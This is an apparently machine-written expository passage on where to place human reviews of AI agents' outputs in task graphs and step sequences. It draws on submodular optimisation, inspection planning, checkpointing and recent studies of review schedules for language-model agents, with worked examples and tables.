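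Reviewing a chart is worth 21 and reviewing a table is worth 20. A team with time for two reviews could choose them in three ways.

| Method | Outputs reviewed | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the two highest values | Both charts | 21 |
| Take the highest value, then whatever adds most to it | One chart and one table | 31 |
| Try every pair | Both tables | 40 |

Trying every set gives the best answer but quickly becomes impractical. The middle method, the *greedy algorithm*, picks one review at a time and recalculates the remaining values after each pick. Its result here is 78 percent of the best possible, and it can never do much worse on problems of this type.

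### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

Let f(S) be the loss averted by reviewing the set S, which is L(∅) − L(S) in the earlier notation. The function f is *submodular* if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every output v outside B,

f(A ∪ {v}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B).

A review then adds at least as much to a small set of reviews as to a larger set that contains the small one. In the example, reviewing a chart averts 21 if nobody has reviewed anything else, 11 if someone has reviewed one table, and 1 if someone has reviewed both tables.

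Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved that the greedy algorithm does well whenever f is submodular and extra reviews never do harm. With k reviews, it averts at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the most that any k reviews could avert. This is 75 percent for two reviews and 65 percent for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

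To prove the bound, let S be the set of reviews the greedy algorithm has chosen so far, and let S* be the best set of k reviews. Adding all of S* to S would raise the value to at least f(S*). Because returns diminish, the reviews in S* together add no more than the sum of what each would add to S by itself. So at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap between f(S) and f(S*), and the greedy choice adds at least as much as that one. Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the previous gap, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of f(S*). The lecture notes *Optimization of submodular functions* add that the argument works however the algorithm breaks ties.

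The same reasoning gives a better estimate once the algorithm has finished. No set of k reviews can avert more than f(S) plus the k largest gains from adding a single output to S. After the greedy algorithm has picked a chart and the sales table, which together avert 31, adding the cost table would avert 10 more and adding the other chart would avert nothing more. No pair of reviews can therefore avert more than 41. The team knows that its choice achieves at least 31/41, or about 76 percent, of the best value without having to find the best pair.

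More computation improves the guarantee somewhat. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) describes a method that tries every possible starting set of a given size and then completes each one greedily. For ten reviews, trying every first review raises the guarantee from 65 to 69 percent, and trying every first pair raises it to 73 percent. The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee more with the same order of computation.

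### Sensors in water pipes and on blogs

The best-known use of this theory is placing sensors. In 2007, Leskovec and colleagues worked on the US Environmental Protection Agency's problem of where to put sensors in a city's water network to detect contamination early. Lecture slides by Leskovec (2009) describe the network, which had 21,000 nodes and 25,000 pipes. The researchers simulated 3.6 million contamination scenarios, which took a month on 50 machines, and recorded when the contamination reached each node.

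In each scenario, a sensor saves the nodes that the contamination would otherwise have reached after its alarm. Two sensors save every node that either would have saved alone, counting the overlap once. This gives diminishing returns in each scenario, and averaging over scenarios preserves them.

Recalculating the gain from every possible sensor after each pick would be slow. A sensor's gain cannot rise as others are picked, so the algorithm keeps the old gains in a sorted list and recalculates only the top one. If the new gain is still higher than the old ones below it, the algorithm picks that sensor without recalculating the rest. This *lazy* version makes the same choices as the ordinary greedy algorithm. It was about ten times as fast on the water network, and 700 times as fast on a second problem, choosing which blogs to read to hear about stories early.

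For the blogs, the greedy choice was within 13 percent of the best possible, according to an estimate made after the run, whereas the general guarantee allows a shortfall of 37 percent. Simple heuristics did much worse on both problems. Leskovec concludes from the water network that one has to account for how contamination spreads, which is consistent with the poor results of centrality scores in the five-output example.

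The blog problem also resembles review because reading takes time. When only the number of blogs was limited, the algorithm picked large political blogs such as Instapundit, which publish many posts. When the total number of posts was limited instead, it picked many small blogs that each covered few stories. Leskovec and colleagues got good results with few blogs and few posts by counting both toward the limit. A reviewer similarly spends time getting used to each new output as well as reading it.

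The simple greedy algorithm can also fail when reviews take different amounts of time. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours. Reviewing a plan takes all eight and averts a loss of 8, while reviewing a caption takes six minutes and averts a loss of 0.2. Picking by loss averted per hour selects the caption, which leaves too little time for the plan. Ignoring review time can be just as bad, because the algorithm then picks a long review over a short one that averts almost as much loss. Leskovec and colleagues run the algorithm both ways and keep the better result, which guarantees about 32 percent of the best possible value.

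To place reviews this way, a team would need a large collection of errors, equivalent to the contamination scenarios, with a record of the outputs in which a reviewer could notice each one. Ro and colleagues come closest with their 15,000 runs with planted faults, but they measured the damage to the final answer and did not record which earlier outputs would have let a reviewer notice the fault.

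### Reviews that are informative about other outputs

A review can change what a team believes about outputs that nobody has read. If a total in a report matches the original invoices, the steps that produced it were probably right too. Krause and Guestrin have studied in detail how to choose which quantities to observe in order to learn the most about all of them.

Krause and Guestrin, in *Near-Optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an algorithm that comes as close as one likes to the 63 percent guarantee when the aim is to reduce uncertainty. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But reducing uncertainty is not the same as making better decisions, for which two observations can be worth more together than separately. For example,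 someone who needs to know whether two tables agree learns nothing about that from reading only one of them.

*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2009) gives an exact solution for one simple structure, a *chain*, in which each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours, like the temperature of a room from hour to hour. Once the noon temperature is known, the morning readings don't help predict the afternoon any further, so an exact observation splits the chain into two independent pieces. The algorithm finds the best observations for short stretches and combines these into the best set for the whole chain. For a chain of length n, it needs about n³/6 calculations for each unit of budget.

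The exact solution was only moderately better than the greedy one. In temperature data from an office building, it reduced uncertainty by several percentage points more when it could use fewer than half of the 24 hourly readings. With more readings, the two methods chose almost the same hours. In a task where experts help find the edges of certain DNA regions, six questions chosen by the exact method left 25 percent fewer classification errors than six chosen greedily. In a third test, on classifying names in text, an expert's answer for the word "Simmons" also let the program correct its label for the "P." before it.

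Finding the best set becomes much harder if the structure is even slightly more complex. It is *NP^PP-complete* for two chains that influence each other, or for a network that branches like a tree. A typical problem in this class is to fix half of the variables in a logical formula so that the formula is true for most settings of the other half. Choosing reviews is similar because the chosen set must work well across a huge number of possible combinations of errors. On a star, with one hidden cause and several independent clues, even calculating the value of a given set of observations is intractable.

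These results concern the worst cases of large problems, so they matter less for a small task graph. There are only 142,506 ways to choose five reviews out of 30 outputs, and a computer can try them all if it can calculate the expected loss quickly. In the five-output example, that calculation takes a few multiplications because the errors are independent and reviewing one output gives no information about the others. The exact method for chains also has limited use because it assumes that an observation is always right. A reviewer with a catch rate below 1 leaves some doubt about the reviewed output, so the two sides of the chain remain statistically dependent.

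### Letting each result guide the next review

The team can often do better by waiting for the result of each review before choosing the next output than by picking the whole set in advance. In Krause and Guestrin's temperature data, the best sequential plan beat the best fixed set, most clearly when it could use more than half of the readings.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the greedy guarantee to such plans. One example is placing sensors that may turn out to be broken once installed, so the best place for the next one depends on which of the earlier ones work. If the expected gain from each remaining item never rises as results come in, and no item is expected to do harm, then picking the item with the highest expected gain at every step achieves at least 63 percent of what the best possible plan would.

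Reviews satisfy this condition when the only uncertainty is whether a review will fail, for example because the reviewer can't follow the output. But finding an error can make other reviews more valuable. Suppose an agent has written several datasets. There is a 10 percent chance that someone configured the agent wrongly, in which case half of its datasets are wrong. Otherwise, 1 percent are wrong. Before any review, each dataset has a 5.9 percent chance of being wrong. If the reviewer checks one dataset and finds an error, the chance for each of the others rises to 43 percent. If the reviewer finds no error in it, the chance falls to 3.6 percent.

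After finding an error in one of an agent's datasets, it makes sense to read the others, and an adaptive greedy rule would do so. But the rule ignores the value of the first review in revealing whether the agent works properly, so it may never choose that review. Golovin and Krause show that the resulting loss can be very large in principle. When expected gains can rise, no fast algorithm for choosing among n items can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best plan's value, under standard assumptions about computation.

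### Detecting errors and correcting them

Whether the greedy guarantee applies to a task graph depends on what reviewers do with the errors they find. In the combined-report version of the five-output example, the client gets a report worth 30 if all five outputs are right and nothing of value otherwise. In the first case, reviewers correct every error in the outputs they review. In the second, they can't correct errors, but a wrong report does harm of 30 if the client receives it, and the team stops the report if a reviewer finds any error. The table shows the loss averted in each case.

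| Outputs reviewed | Loss averted by correcting | Added by the latest review | Loss averted by stopping | Added by the latest review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| A1, A2 | 7.39 | 4.10 | 10.80 | 4.80 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 12.52 | 5.13 | 14.64 | 3.84 |
| A1, A2, A3, D | 15.37 | 2.85 | 16.18 | 1.54 |
| All five | 16.87 | 1.50 | 16.87 | 0.69 |

Stopping has diminishing returns because one detected error is enough, so reviewing A2 matters only when the review of A1 has found nothing. Correcting has increasing returns because a corrected A1 is useful only if everything else is right, and reviewing A2 makes that more likely. Reviewing both is therefore worth 7.39, although reviewing either alone is worth only 3.28. Reviewing the dataset D then adds 2.85, almost twice the 1.46 it is worth alone, but less than the analyses add because D is less likely to be wrong. A function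 with increasing returns of this kind is *supermodular*.

More generally, suppose that any of several reviews can reveal an error and that someone then fixes it at its source. Let ℓ(x) be the expected loss from a possible error x, and r(x, v) the probability that a review of v reveals x if it is there. If the reviews succeed or fail independently, the loss averted is

f(S) = Σ ℓ(x) · [1 − Π (1 − r(x, v))],

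where the sum runs over all possible errors and the product over the reviewed outputs. This function is submodular. For example, if an error in a dataset has a 60 percent chance of being visible to the reviewer of each analysis, the first analysis review catches it 60 percent of the time, the second adds 24 percentage points and the third adds 10. Returns diminish even if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The formula does assume that the losses from different errors add up, though. If two errors can spoil the same deliverable, fixing one is worth more once someone has fixed the other, and increasing returns can come back.

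Corrections can also have diminishing returns when outputs are redundant. In the earlier example of two agents that independently work out the same figure, one correct figure is enough for a correct result, so once a reviewer has corrected one, reviewing the other adds nothing.

In the five-output example with separate analyses, reviews of A1 and A2 don't affect each other's value because they concern different deliverables. Reviews of D and A1 do interact, since they are worth 2.28 and 1.71 alone but 4.18 together, slightly more than their sum of 3.99. Greedy choice still finds the best pair.

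The *supermodular degree*, due to Feige and Izsak and discussed in *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018), is one measure of how far a problem departs from diminishing returns. For each item, it counts how many others can ever increase that item's added value, then takes the largest count. According to the paper, the degree can reach its maximum even when the items reinforce each other very little. In both versions of the five-output example, the degree is 4, the highest possible, because reviewing any of the other four outputs can make a review of D more valuable. Yet two reviews reinforce each other much more in the combined report.

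### When greedy choice fails

Increasing returns can make the greedy algorithm choose badly, though they don't always. Suppose two outputs are both certain to be wrong and feed a deliverable worth 10. Correcting only one of them gains nothing, and correcting both gains 10. Two other reviews, independent of these and of each other, would gain 0.5 each. With time for two reviews, the greedy algorithm picks the independent ones and gains 1 in total. If they were worth 0.005 each, it would gain only a thousandth of the best value, and smaller gains would lower that fraction further, so the algorithm can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best value.

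The same problem can arise when the outputs are only likely to be wrong. If each is wrong 90 percent of the time, correcting one gains 0.9 and correcting both gains 9.9. The greedy algorithm would still choose two unrelated reviews worth 1 each over this pair.

Costs create a similar problem. Suppose each review in the combined report costs 3.5. No single review is worth that much, so a team that considers one review at a time would review nothing. But reviewing all three analyses averts 12.52 and costs 10.5. This could not happen with diminishing returns, because a set of reviews would never be worth more than the sum of its members' separate values.

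A simple remedy is to let the algorithm choose bundles as well as single outputs. If it can pick both faulty inputs of a deliverable in one step, it computes a gain of 5 per review and finds the best answer in the first example. Bundles work well when each deliverable has few doubtful inputs and shares few of them with other deliverables.

The problem can be hard for any method when deliverables share many inputs. Suppose every deliverable needs exactly two outputs, and all outputs are certain to be wrong. Draw each output as a point and each deliverable as a line between the two points it needs. Choosing k reviews then means finding the k points with the most lines among them, which is the *densest k-subgraph* problem. *Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (2025) cites a 2017 result by Manurangsi, which implies that, under a common assumption about computation, no fast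 algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. Other works it cites give good approximations for graphs of special shapes, so the difficulty depends on how the deliverables overlap.

The opposite extreme is surprisingly easy. If there is a single deliverable and every output must be right, its probability of being right is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If eᵥ is the probability that output v has an error of its own, a perfect review of v adds

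−log(1 − eᵥ)

to the logarithm of that probability, whatever else the team reviews. In the combined report, using natural logarithms, an analysis adds 0.223, the dataset 0.105 and the plan 0.051. The set with the largest total also gives the report its highest probability of being right. With equal review times, the team just picks the outputs most likely to be wrong, and this is optimal for any number of reviews. With different times it is an ordinary knapsack problem, because each output now has a fixed value. If a reviewer has a catch rate of r, the amount added becomes log[(1 − eᵥ(1 − r)) / (1 − eᵥ)].

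The team can use the logarithms to choose which outputs to review, but not how many. To choose the number, the team has to convert the total back into money for each possible number of reviews and subtract the cost of those reviews. At 3.5 per review, three reviews are best for the combined report, with a net gain of 2.02. The method also fails if an output is certain to be wrong, because the logarithm is then infinite. In that case, the team has to correct all such outputs or give up on the deliverable. With several deliverables, the expected loss is a sum of products, which logarithms can't simplify.

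### Strong correctors in a consensus network

The closest attempt to apply submodularity to groups of language models places strong models among weak ones. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) considers a network of cheap, unreliable agents that repeatedly move their opinions towards the average of their neighbours'. Unknown faults push some agents away from the truth. A *corrector* placed at one agent pulls it towards the truth, and its influence spreads through the network. Stronger correctors cost more, and the problem is to choose which ones to buy and where to put them.

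Let L be the network's Laplacian, a matrix that has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. (It has nothing to do with the expected loss L(S).) A set R of correctors with strengths wᵢ gives the matrix

M(R) = L + κI + W,

where κ is the strength of a common anchor and W is a diagonal matrix with wᵢ in the position of each corrected agent. If g lists the pushes from the faults, the opinions settle at a distance M(R)⁻¹g from the truth. Itkin measures the overall error by the sum of the diagonal entries of M(R)⁻¹, a standard measure that is closely related to the average squared error.

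Itkin proves that the reduction in this error is submodular even when correctors differ in strength. The proof assumes that influence runs equally in both directions along each link, which makes M(R) symmetric, and that every off-diagonal entry is zero or negative. The entries of the inverse are then never negative, so strengthening one corrector never increases what another adds. In a numerical check on 6,000 cases, Itkin found no violations, compared with about 170 for matrices without this structure. When correctors have different costs, Itkin restores the full 63 percent guarantee with Sviridenko's method, which tries every starting set of up to three correctors and then picks the rest by gain per unit of cost.

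Another result concerns whether to buy a few strong correctors or many weaker ones. Let w(c) be the strength that a corrector of cost c provides. If every agent is linked to every other and strength has diminishing returns to cost, the best plan is to spread the budget evenly over all N agents. Putting everything into one corrector is best if

(N + κ + w) · w″ ≥ 3 · (w′)²

at every cost up to the full budget, where w′ and w″ are the first and second derivatives. This demands sharply increasing returns. For example, if strength is the square of the cost and N + κ is 20, the condition holds only for budgets up to 2.

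Itkin estimated the shape of w from the Qwen3 family of models, using the number of parameters as the cost. Each model was given evidence and two answers to a question, and its strength was the probability it assigned to the right answer. On factual questions, strength rose from 0.86 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 at 1.7 billion, then levelled off at about 0.95. Google's Gemma 4 models showed the same plateau. On arithmetic problems, strength levelled off at a larger model size, at about 0.98. In both cases, many small correctors would work better than a few large ones at the same total cost.

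When predicting the output of short programs, by contrast, models with up to 1.7 billion parameters were guessing, and accuracy then rose to 0.56 at 4 billion, 0.60 at 8 billion and 0.72 at 14 billion. Itkin takes this as a case for concentrating the budget. Models below a certain size are clearly useless as correctors for this task, but the case for concentration beyond that size is weaker. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points per billion parameters from 1.7 to 4 billion, 1 point from 4 to 8 billion and 2 points from 8 to 14 billion, so the gains didn't accelerate steadily. Itkin's theorem also requires more than ordinary acceleration.

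Itkin placed correctors in a network of 25 small language models that copied their neighbours' opinions, with six fixed on a falsehood. It took about two correctors on the best-connected agents, or about seven placed at random, for the truth to win half of the time. But when Itkin gave the agents evidence about the question, they relied on it instead of their neighbours, and good placement no longer helped. Bu and colleagues' pipelines likewise recovered from errors when later stages could see the original problem.

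A corrector in a well-connected position also spreads its own mistakes. Itkin replaced the infallible correctors with a reasoning model that was right 89 percent of the time. It took about four of these in the best positions, or ten in random ones, to give the truth an even chance. The models tended to fail on the same questions, but in this small test Itkin found no clear difference between them and simulated correctors with independent errors. A human reviewer who introduces an error into a plan can do similar damage to everything built on it.

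Itkin's guarantee doesn't carry over to task graphs, where a dataset influences the agent that uses it but the agent doesn't influence the dataset. M(R) is therefore no longer symmetric, and Itkin leaves open whether a guarantee holds in this case. The aim also differs. In a consensus network, moving any agent closer to the truth slightly reduces the average error, but a report that needs every input to be right gains nothing if only some are corrected. Suppose two such reports each rest on two outputs that are certain to be wrong, and a team can review only two outputs. If it reviews one from each report, both reports will still be wrong. It can get one report right by reviewing both of that report's outputs.

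## In a sequence of steps, should reviews come early, evenly or at the end?

Even spacing is a good default for reviews in a *chain*, where each step uses only the output of the step before. It is the best choice when every step is equally likely to go wrong and every review takes the same effort. Earlier reviews make sense just before work that uses a lot of resources, or if the reviewer has to reread everything each time. A single review at the end can be best when agents can redo work easily.

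### Inspection on a production line

Factories faced the same choice decades ago. Each stage of a production line may spoil some items, and the factory can inspect them after any stage. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006), a successor to Raz's 1986 survey, describes the trade-off. A factory that inspects only finished products spends little on inspection but wastes work on items an early stage has already ruined. Inspecting half-finished items avoids some of this waste but requires more inspections. Missed defects reach customers and lead to repairs, refunds and a damaged reputation.

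Lindsay and Bishop showed in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) that at each point in a sequence, it is cheapest to inspect either every item or none. Trippi explains in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968) that this holds when the costs of inspections and of escaped defects are both proportional to the number of items. If inspecting one item saves more than it costs, so does inspecting the next. The result assumes that the factory knows its error rates, so a team that doesn't know them still has a reason to review a random sample.

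The remaining question is which points to choose. Let c(i, j) be the cost of everything between an inspection after stage i and the next one after stage j: the processing, the second inspection and any repairs. Let F(j) be the lowest possible cost of reaching an inspection after stage j. Then

F(j) = min [F(i) + c(i, j)], over all i < j, with F(0) = 0.

This is a *dynamic programme*, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and reusing the answers. It works because a perfect inspection removes every defective item, so choices made before the inspection don't affect costs after it. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) treats the problem as finding the shortest route through a network of inspection points, where c(i, j) is the distance from i to j. A line of 30 stages has over a billion possible plans, but the method needs only about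 500 values of c(i, j).

Suppose a factory puts 1,000 items through three stages, and each stage ruins 10 percent of the good items it receives. Processing an item costs 10 per stage, inspecting it costs 2, and a defective item that reaches a customer costs 50. The factory throws away any defective item it finds. Every inspection plan produces 729 good items.

| Inspect after | Processing | Inspection | Escaped defects | Total cost |
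|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stage | 30,000 | 0 | 13,550 | 43,550 |
| Stage 2 | 28,100 | 2,000 | 4,050 | 34,150 |
| Stage 3 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 32,000 |
| Stages 1 and 3 | 28,000 | 3,800 | 0 | 31,800 |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 28,100 | 3,620 | 0 | 31,720 |
| All stages | 27,100 | 5,420 | 0 | 32,520 |

The final inspection provides most of the benefit. Adding another after stage 2 saves only 280 more, less than 1 percent, and moving it to stage 1 makes little difference. Trippi also found that the placement of inspection points had fairly little effect on total cost.

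Placement matters more if the stages differ. If processing an item at stage 3 cost 40 instead of 10, inspecting after stage 2 would save 5,980, because the factory would not do expensive work on items already ruined. A team using agents has the same reason to review a plan before a long experiment starts.

Two extensions bring the method closer to human review. White also covers limited inspection effort, which corresponds to a review budget. Eppen and Hurst, in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), allow inspectors to make mistakes. Items may then still be defective after an inspection, so the factory has to track how likely that is. Usually it should inspect in one range of probabilities and not in another, but Eppen and Hurst found exceptions.

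Most of this research covers only single lines. Mandroli and colleagues classify 58 inspection studies, ten of which include lines that merge or branch, as task graphs usually do.

### Silent errors in long computations

Large computations can suffer *silent errors*, which change a result without crashing the program, so nobody notices them until a check runs. To avoid restarting from the beginning, the program regularly saves its state. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, work out how often to verify and save. If saving is faster than verifying, the program should save several times for each verification, and if verifying is faster, it should verify several times for each save.

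Saving an agent's output costs far less than having a person review it, so a team should keep every intermediate output, even if it reviews only a few. When a review finds an error, the team can return to the last correct output instead of the last reviewed one. If the error is visible in every output after the one where it arose, a reviewer can find its origin among 16 saved outputs with about four checks, by halving the range each time.

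Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best interval between checks for language-model agents. In their model, an agent takes n steps, each of which goes wrong with probability e, and a perfect check after every k steps costs as much as c steps of work. If the check fails, the agent redoes all k steps. The expected total cost is

T(k) = (n/k) · (k + c) · (1 − e)⁻ᵏ.

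There are n/k segments, each attempt at a segment costs k + c, and an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. With β = −ln(1 − e), the best interval is

k* = ½ · [√(c² + 4c/β) − c],

which is close to √(c/e) when errors are rare and checks are cheap. In that case, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs checking half as often.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9 percent of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as one step, checking every four steps required the least total work of the intervals tested. The predicted total was equivalent to 24.4 steps, and the measured total was 24.2. According to the formula, checking after every step would take the equivalent of about 34 steps, and checking only at the end about 38. When a check took as much work as four steps, the best interval tested was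 eight steps, and when it took as much as 16, checking only at the end was best.

The checker in this test was a program that never made a mistake, and the researchers set its cost. Errors were much more common at some points in the chains than at others, so the assumption of a constant error rate was only roughly right, but the predictions of total cost were still accurate.

If every step has the same error rate, spacing a fixed number of these checks evenly takes the least work, provided that the last one comes at the end. The work a segment takes rises faster than its length, so uneven spacing adds more work in the longer segments than it saves in the shorter ones.

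Unlike a check that takes fixed effort, a person's review takes longer when the segment is longer. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the effort of a check is proportional to segment length, it is best to check every step. Longer segments then save no reading, and they waste more work when something goes wrong. Waiting is worthwhile only because each review also takes some fixed effort, such as stopping other work and recalling what the task was about. If a review takes a fixed effort a plus b for each step it covers, the formula for k* still applies with c = a/(1 + b).

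For example, suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to become familiar with the work and 5 minutes to read each step, and the team values a step of agent work at one minute of the reviewer's time. Then c is 15/6 = 2.5, and with a 5 percent error rate the best interval between reviews is about six steps.

### An experiment with people

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines how people supervise agents that shop, edit images or play a cooking game. Zhou and colleagues first observed eight users. When the final result looked wrong, the users generally went back to the start, searched for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. The researchers then built a dynamic programme that accounts for the time each of these steps takes and chooses when to ask for a check.

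A study compared scheduled intermediate checks with checking only at the end. Its 48 participants supervised simulated agents through tasks of 8 to 16 steps that contained planted errors. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5 percent), and 39 participants preferred them. They saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

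These savings are for runs that contained an error. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The agent's own running time also made up 78 percent of the total time in the experiment, while checking and finding errors took 22 percent. The study therefore shows that intermediate checks can finish a job sooner, but not that they reduce the reviewer's work.

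### How evidence about early steps fades

A team may also want to learn which step tends to fail, so that it can improve the agent's instructions. Finding the causes of defects can call for different review placements than catching defects does. Mandroli and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied inspection for these two purposes separately.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) examines when a team can identify a faulty step knowing only whether finished jobs succeeded. Later steps make this difficult by obscuring the results of earlier ones. In one example, a part has an 85 percent chance of being within specification after polishing if it was within specification before, 55 percent if it was marginal and 20 percent if it was defective. Inspecting a part only after polishing therefore reveals less about the earlier stages than inspecting it beforehand.

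To measure the evidence, let pᵢ be the probability of result i when step t works properly, and qᵢ its probability when the step is faulty. The strength of the evidence immediately after the step is

Δ² = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ.

If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of this quantity, then at most η^(H−t) · Δ² is left at the end of a process with H steps. Let α be the highest acceptable sum of two probabilities: calling a sound step faulty and calling a faulty step sound. Emadi proves that the team then needs at least

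n ≥ (1 − α)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

finished jobs. The number grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end. Solving for that distance gives the *critical horizon*,

H_crit = ln[nΔ² / (1 − α)²] / ln(1/η).

Steps further than this from the end are out of reach, however cleverly the team analyses the outcomes.

Emadi applies the formula to a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and α = 0.1. The critical horizon is about 48 stages, so final tests can't show whether the earliest stages work properly. One inspection after stage 25 solves this, because no stage is then more than 25 stages from the next test. If each stage preserved 90 percent of the evidence instead of 85, the horizon would be about 72 stages and final tests might be enough.

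Few teams that use agents have 10,000 comparable jobs. With the same values and only 20 jobs, the horizon would be about ten steps. Even this is optimistic, because the formula only gives a distance beyond which the evidence is too weak, and the evidence may also be too weak at shorter distances.

Even spacing is best if all steps blur the evidence equally and the aim is to make the hardest step as easy as possible to judge. The hardest step is the one at the start of the longest gap between inspections. Placing m inspections divides the H steps into m + 1 gaps, so the longest gap is at least H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up, and even spacing achieves this minimum. In simulations with 20 steps and three inspections, Emadi found that even spacing reduced the error for the worst-placed step by 40 to 47 percent compared with early, late or random inspections.

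If some steps blur the evidence more than others, the gaps between inspections should contain equal amounts of blurring instead of equal numbers of steps. Each step contributes ln(1/η), using its own η. To use as few inspections as possible, Emadi places each one as late as the critical horizon allows. In an example with 50 contacts between a company and a customer, the first 11 each preserve 60 percent of the evidence and the rest each preserve 95 percent. One inspection is enough, and this rule puts it after contact 16. By the same formula, it could come after any contact from 4 to 16, and contact 7 would be best for the worst-placed step. All of these are well before the midpoint because most of the evidence is lost early.

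These limits apply to a team that has only the outcomes of finished jobs. A team that has also saved the intermediate outputs can review a suspect step directly. For this purpose, reviewing after the job is as informative as reviewing during it, and no agent has to wait.

### Reviews that explain what the person wants

Some outputs are wrong only in the sense that the person wanted something else. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study an agent that builds a document or web page in T steps for a person who has only partly explained what they want. At K points, the person reads the draft and gives feedback. Luo and Ding choose these points, s₁ to s_K, to minimise

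J = E[Σ (wₜ − zₜ)²] + Σ c(sₖ),

where wₜ is the final version of step t, zₜ is what the person wanted there, E is the average over everything uncertain, and c(s) is the cost of a review after step s.

They assume that the agent drifts further from the person's intention with each step it takes without feedback. The expected squared error r steps after a review is ρ(r), which increases with r and is the same function after every review. The next review reduces the error in the steps since the previous one to a fraction κ of its original size, where κ is the *revision factor*. Steps after the last review keep their full error. They also assume that each review takes more work than the one before, because the person reads the whole draft so far.

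Under these assumptions, the gap before each review in the best schedule is at least as long as the gap before the previous review. Suppose a gap were longer than the next one. Swapping the two would leave the total error unchanged but move the review between them earlier, when there is less to read, so the original schedule couldn't have been the best. The theorem doesn't restrict the gap after the last review.

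This argument depends on later reviews costing more, not on how quickly the agent drifts. Luo and Ding also prove that if reviews cost nothing, the gaps before reviews differ by at most one step. If the cost rises fast enough from step to step, all the reviews should come at the start, after steps 1 to K.

To find a specific schedule, they assume that error grows in proportion to the number of steps since the last review and that reading cost is proportional to the length of the draft. Let λ, the *cost ratio*, be the cost of reading one step divided by the error that one step of drift adds. Their algorithm starts with one step in each gap before a review and none after the last review. It then assigns the remaining steps one at a time, wherever the next step adds least to the total loss. Adding a step to gap j, counting from 0, costs

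κ(dⱼ + 1) + λ(K − j),

where dⱼ is the gap's current length. Adding one after the last review costs d_K + 1.

With 10 steps, 3 reviews, a revision factor of 0.5 and a cost ratio of 1, the gaps start at 1, 1, 1 and 0, which leaves seven spare steps. Another step would add 4, 3 or 2 in the first, second or third gap, but only 1 after the last review, so the first spare step goes there. Once all seven are placed, the gaps are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the reviews fall after steps 1, 3 and 7. The table compares this schedule with some alternatives.

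| Reviews after steps | Remaining error | Reading cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 29.5 | 6 | 35.5 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 13.0 | 11 | 24.0 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10.5 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 10.0 | 18 | 28.0 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 16.0 | 24 | 40.0 |

Reviews after steps 3, 6 and 9 leave less error than the best schedule does, but the reviewer has to read 18 steps' worth of text instead of 11.

The model also favours early reviews because of questionable assumptions about reading. The reviewer spends effort rereading the early steps at every review, but in the model this never improves them further, so a sensible reviewer would read only what is new. If the reviewer does that and the other numbers stay the same, reviews after steps 2, 5 and 8 are among the best schedules, and early reviews no longer have an advantage.

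Reviewers may still need to reread earlier sections, for example if the agent revises them or a new section has to agree with them. But Zhou and colleagues found that each check took 38 percent less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, since participants had only the latest steps to consider. That suggests people rely on what they have already approved.

### Testing the schedules on documents and web pages

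Luo and Ding tested their schedules in two experiments, each with ten steps and three reviews. In the first, a language model wrote related-work sections for 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts. A second model played the human reviewer and had access to the original sections. A separate call to the second model scored the results from 1 to 10 for coverage and accuracy. In the second experiment, a model built ten web pages, and a different model that could see the pages acted as both reviewer and judge. The table shows average scores with standard errors. Reading is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

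| Reviews after steps | Related-work score | Tokens read by the reviewer | Web-page score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

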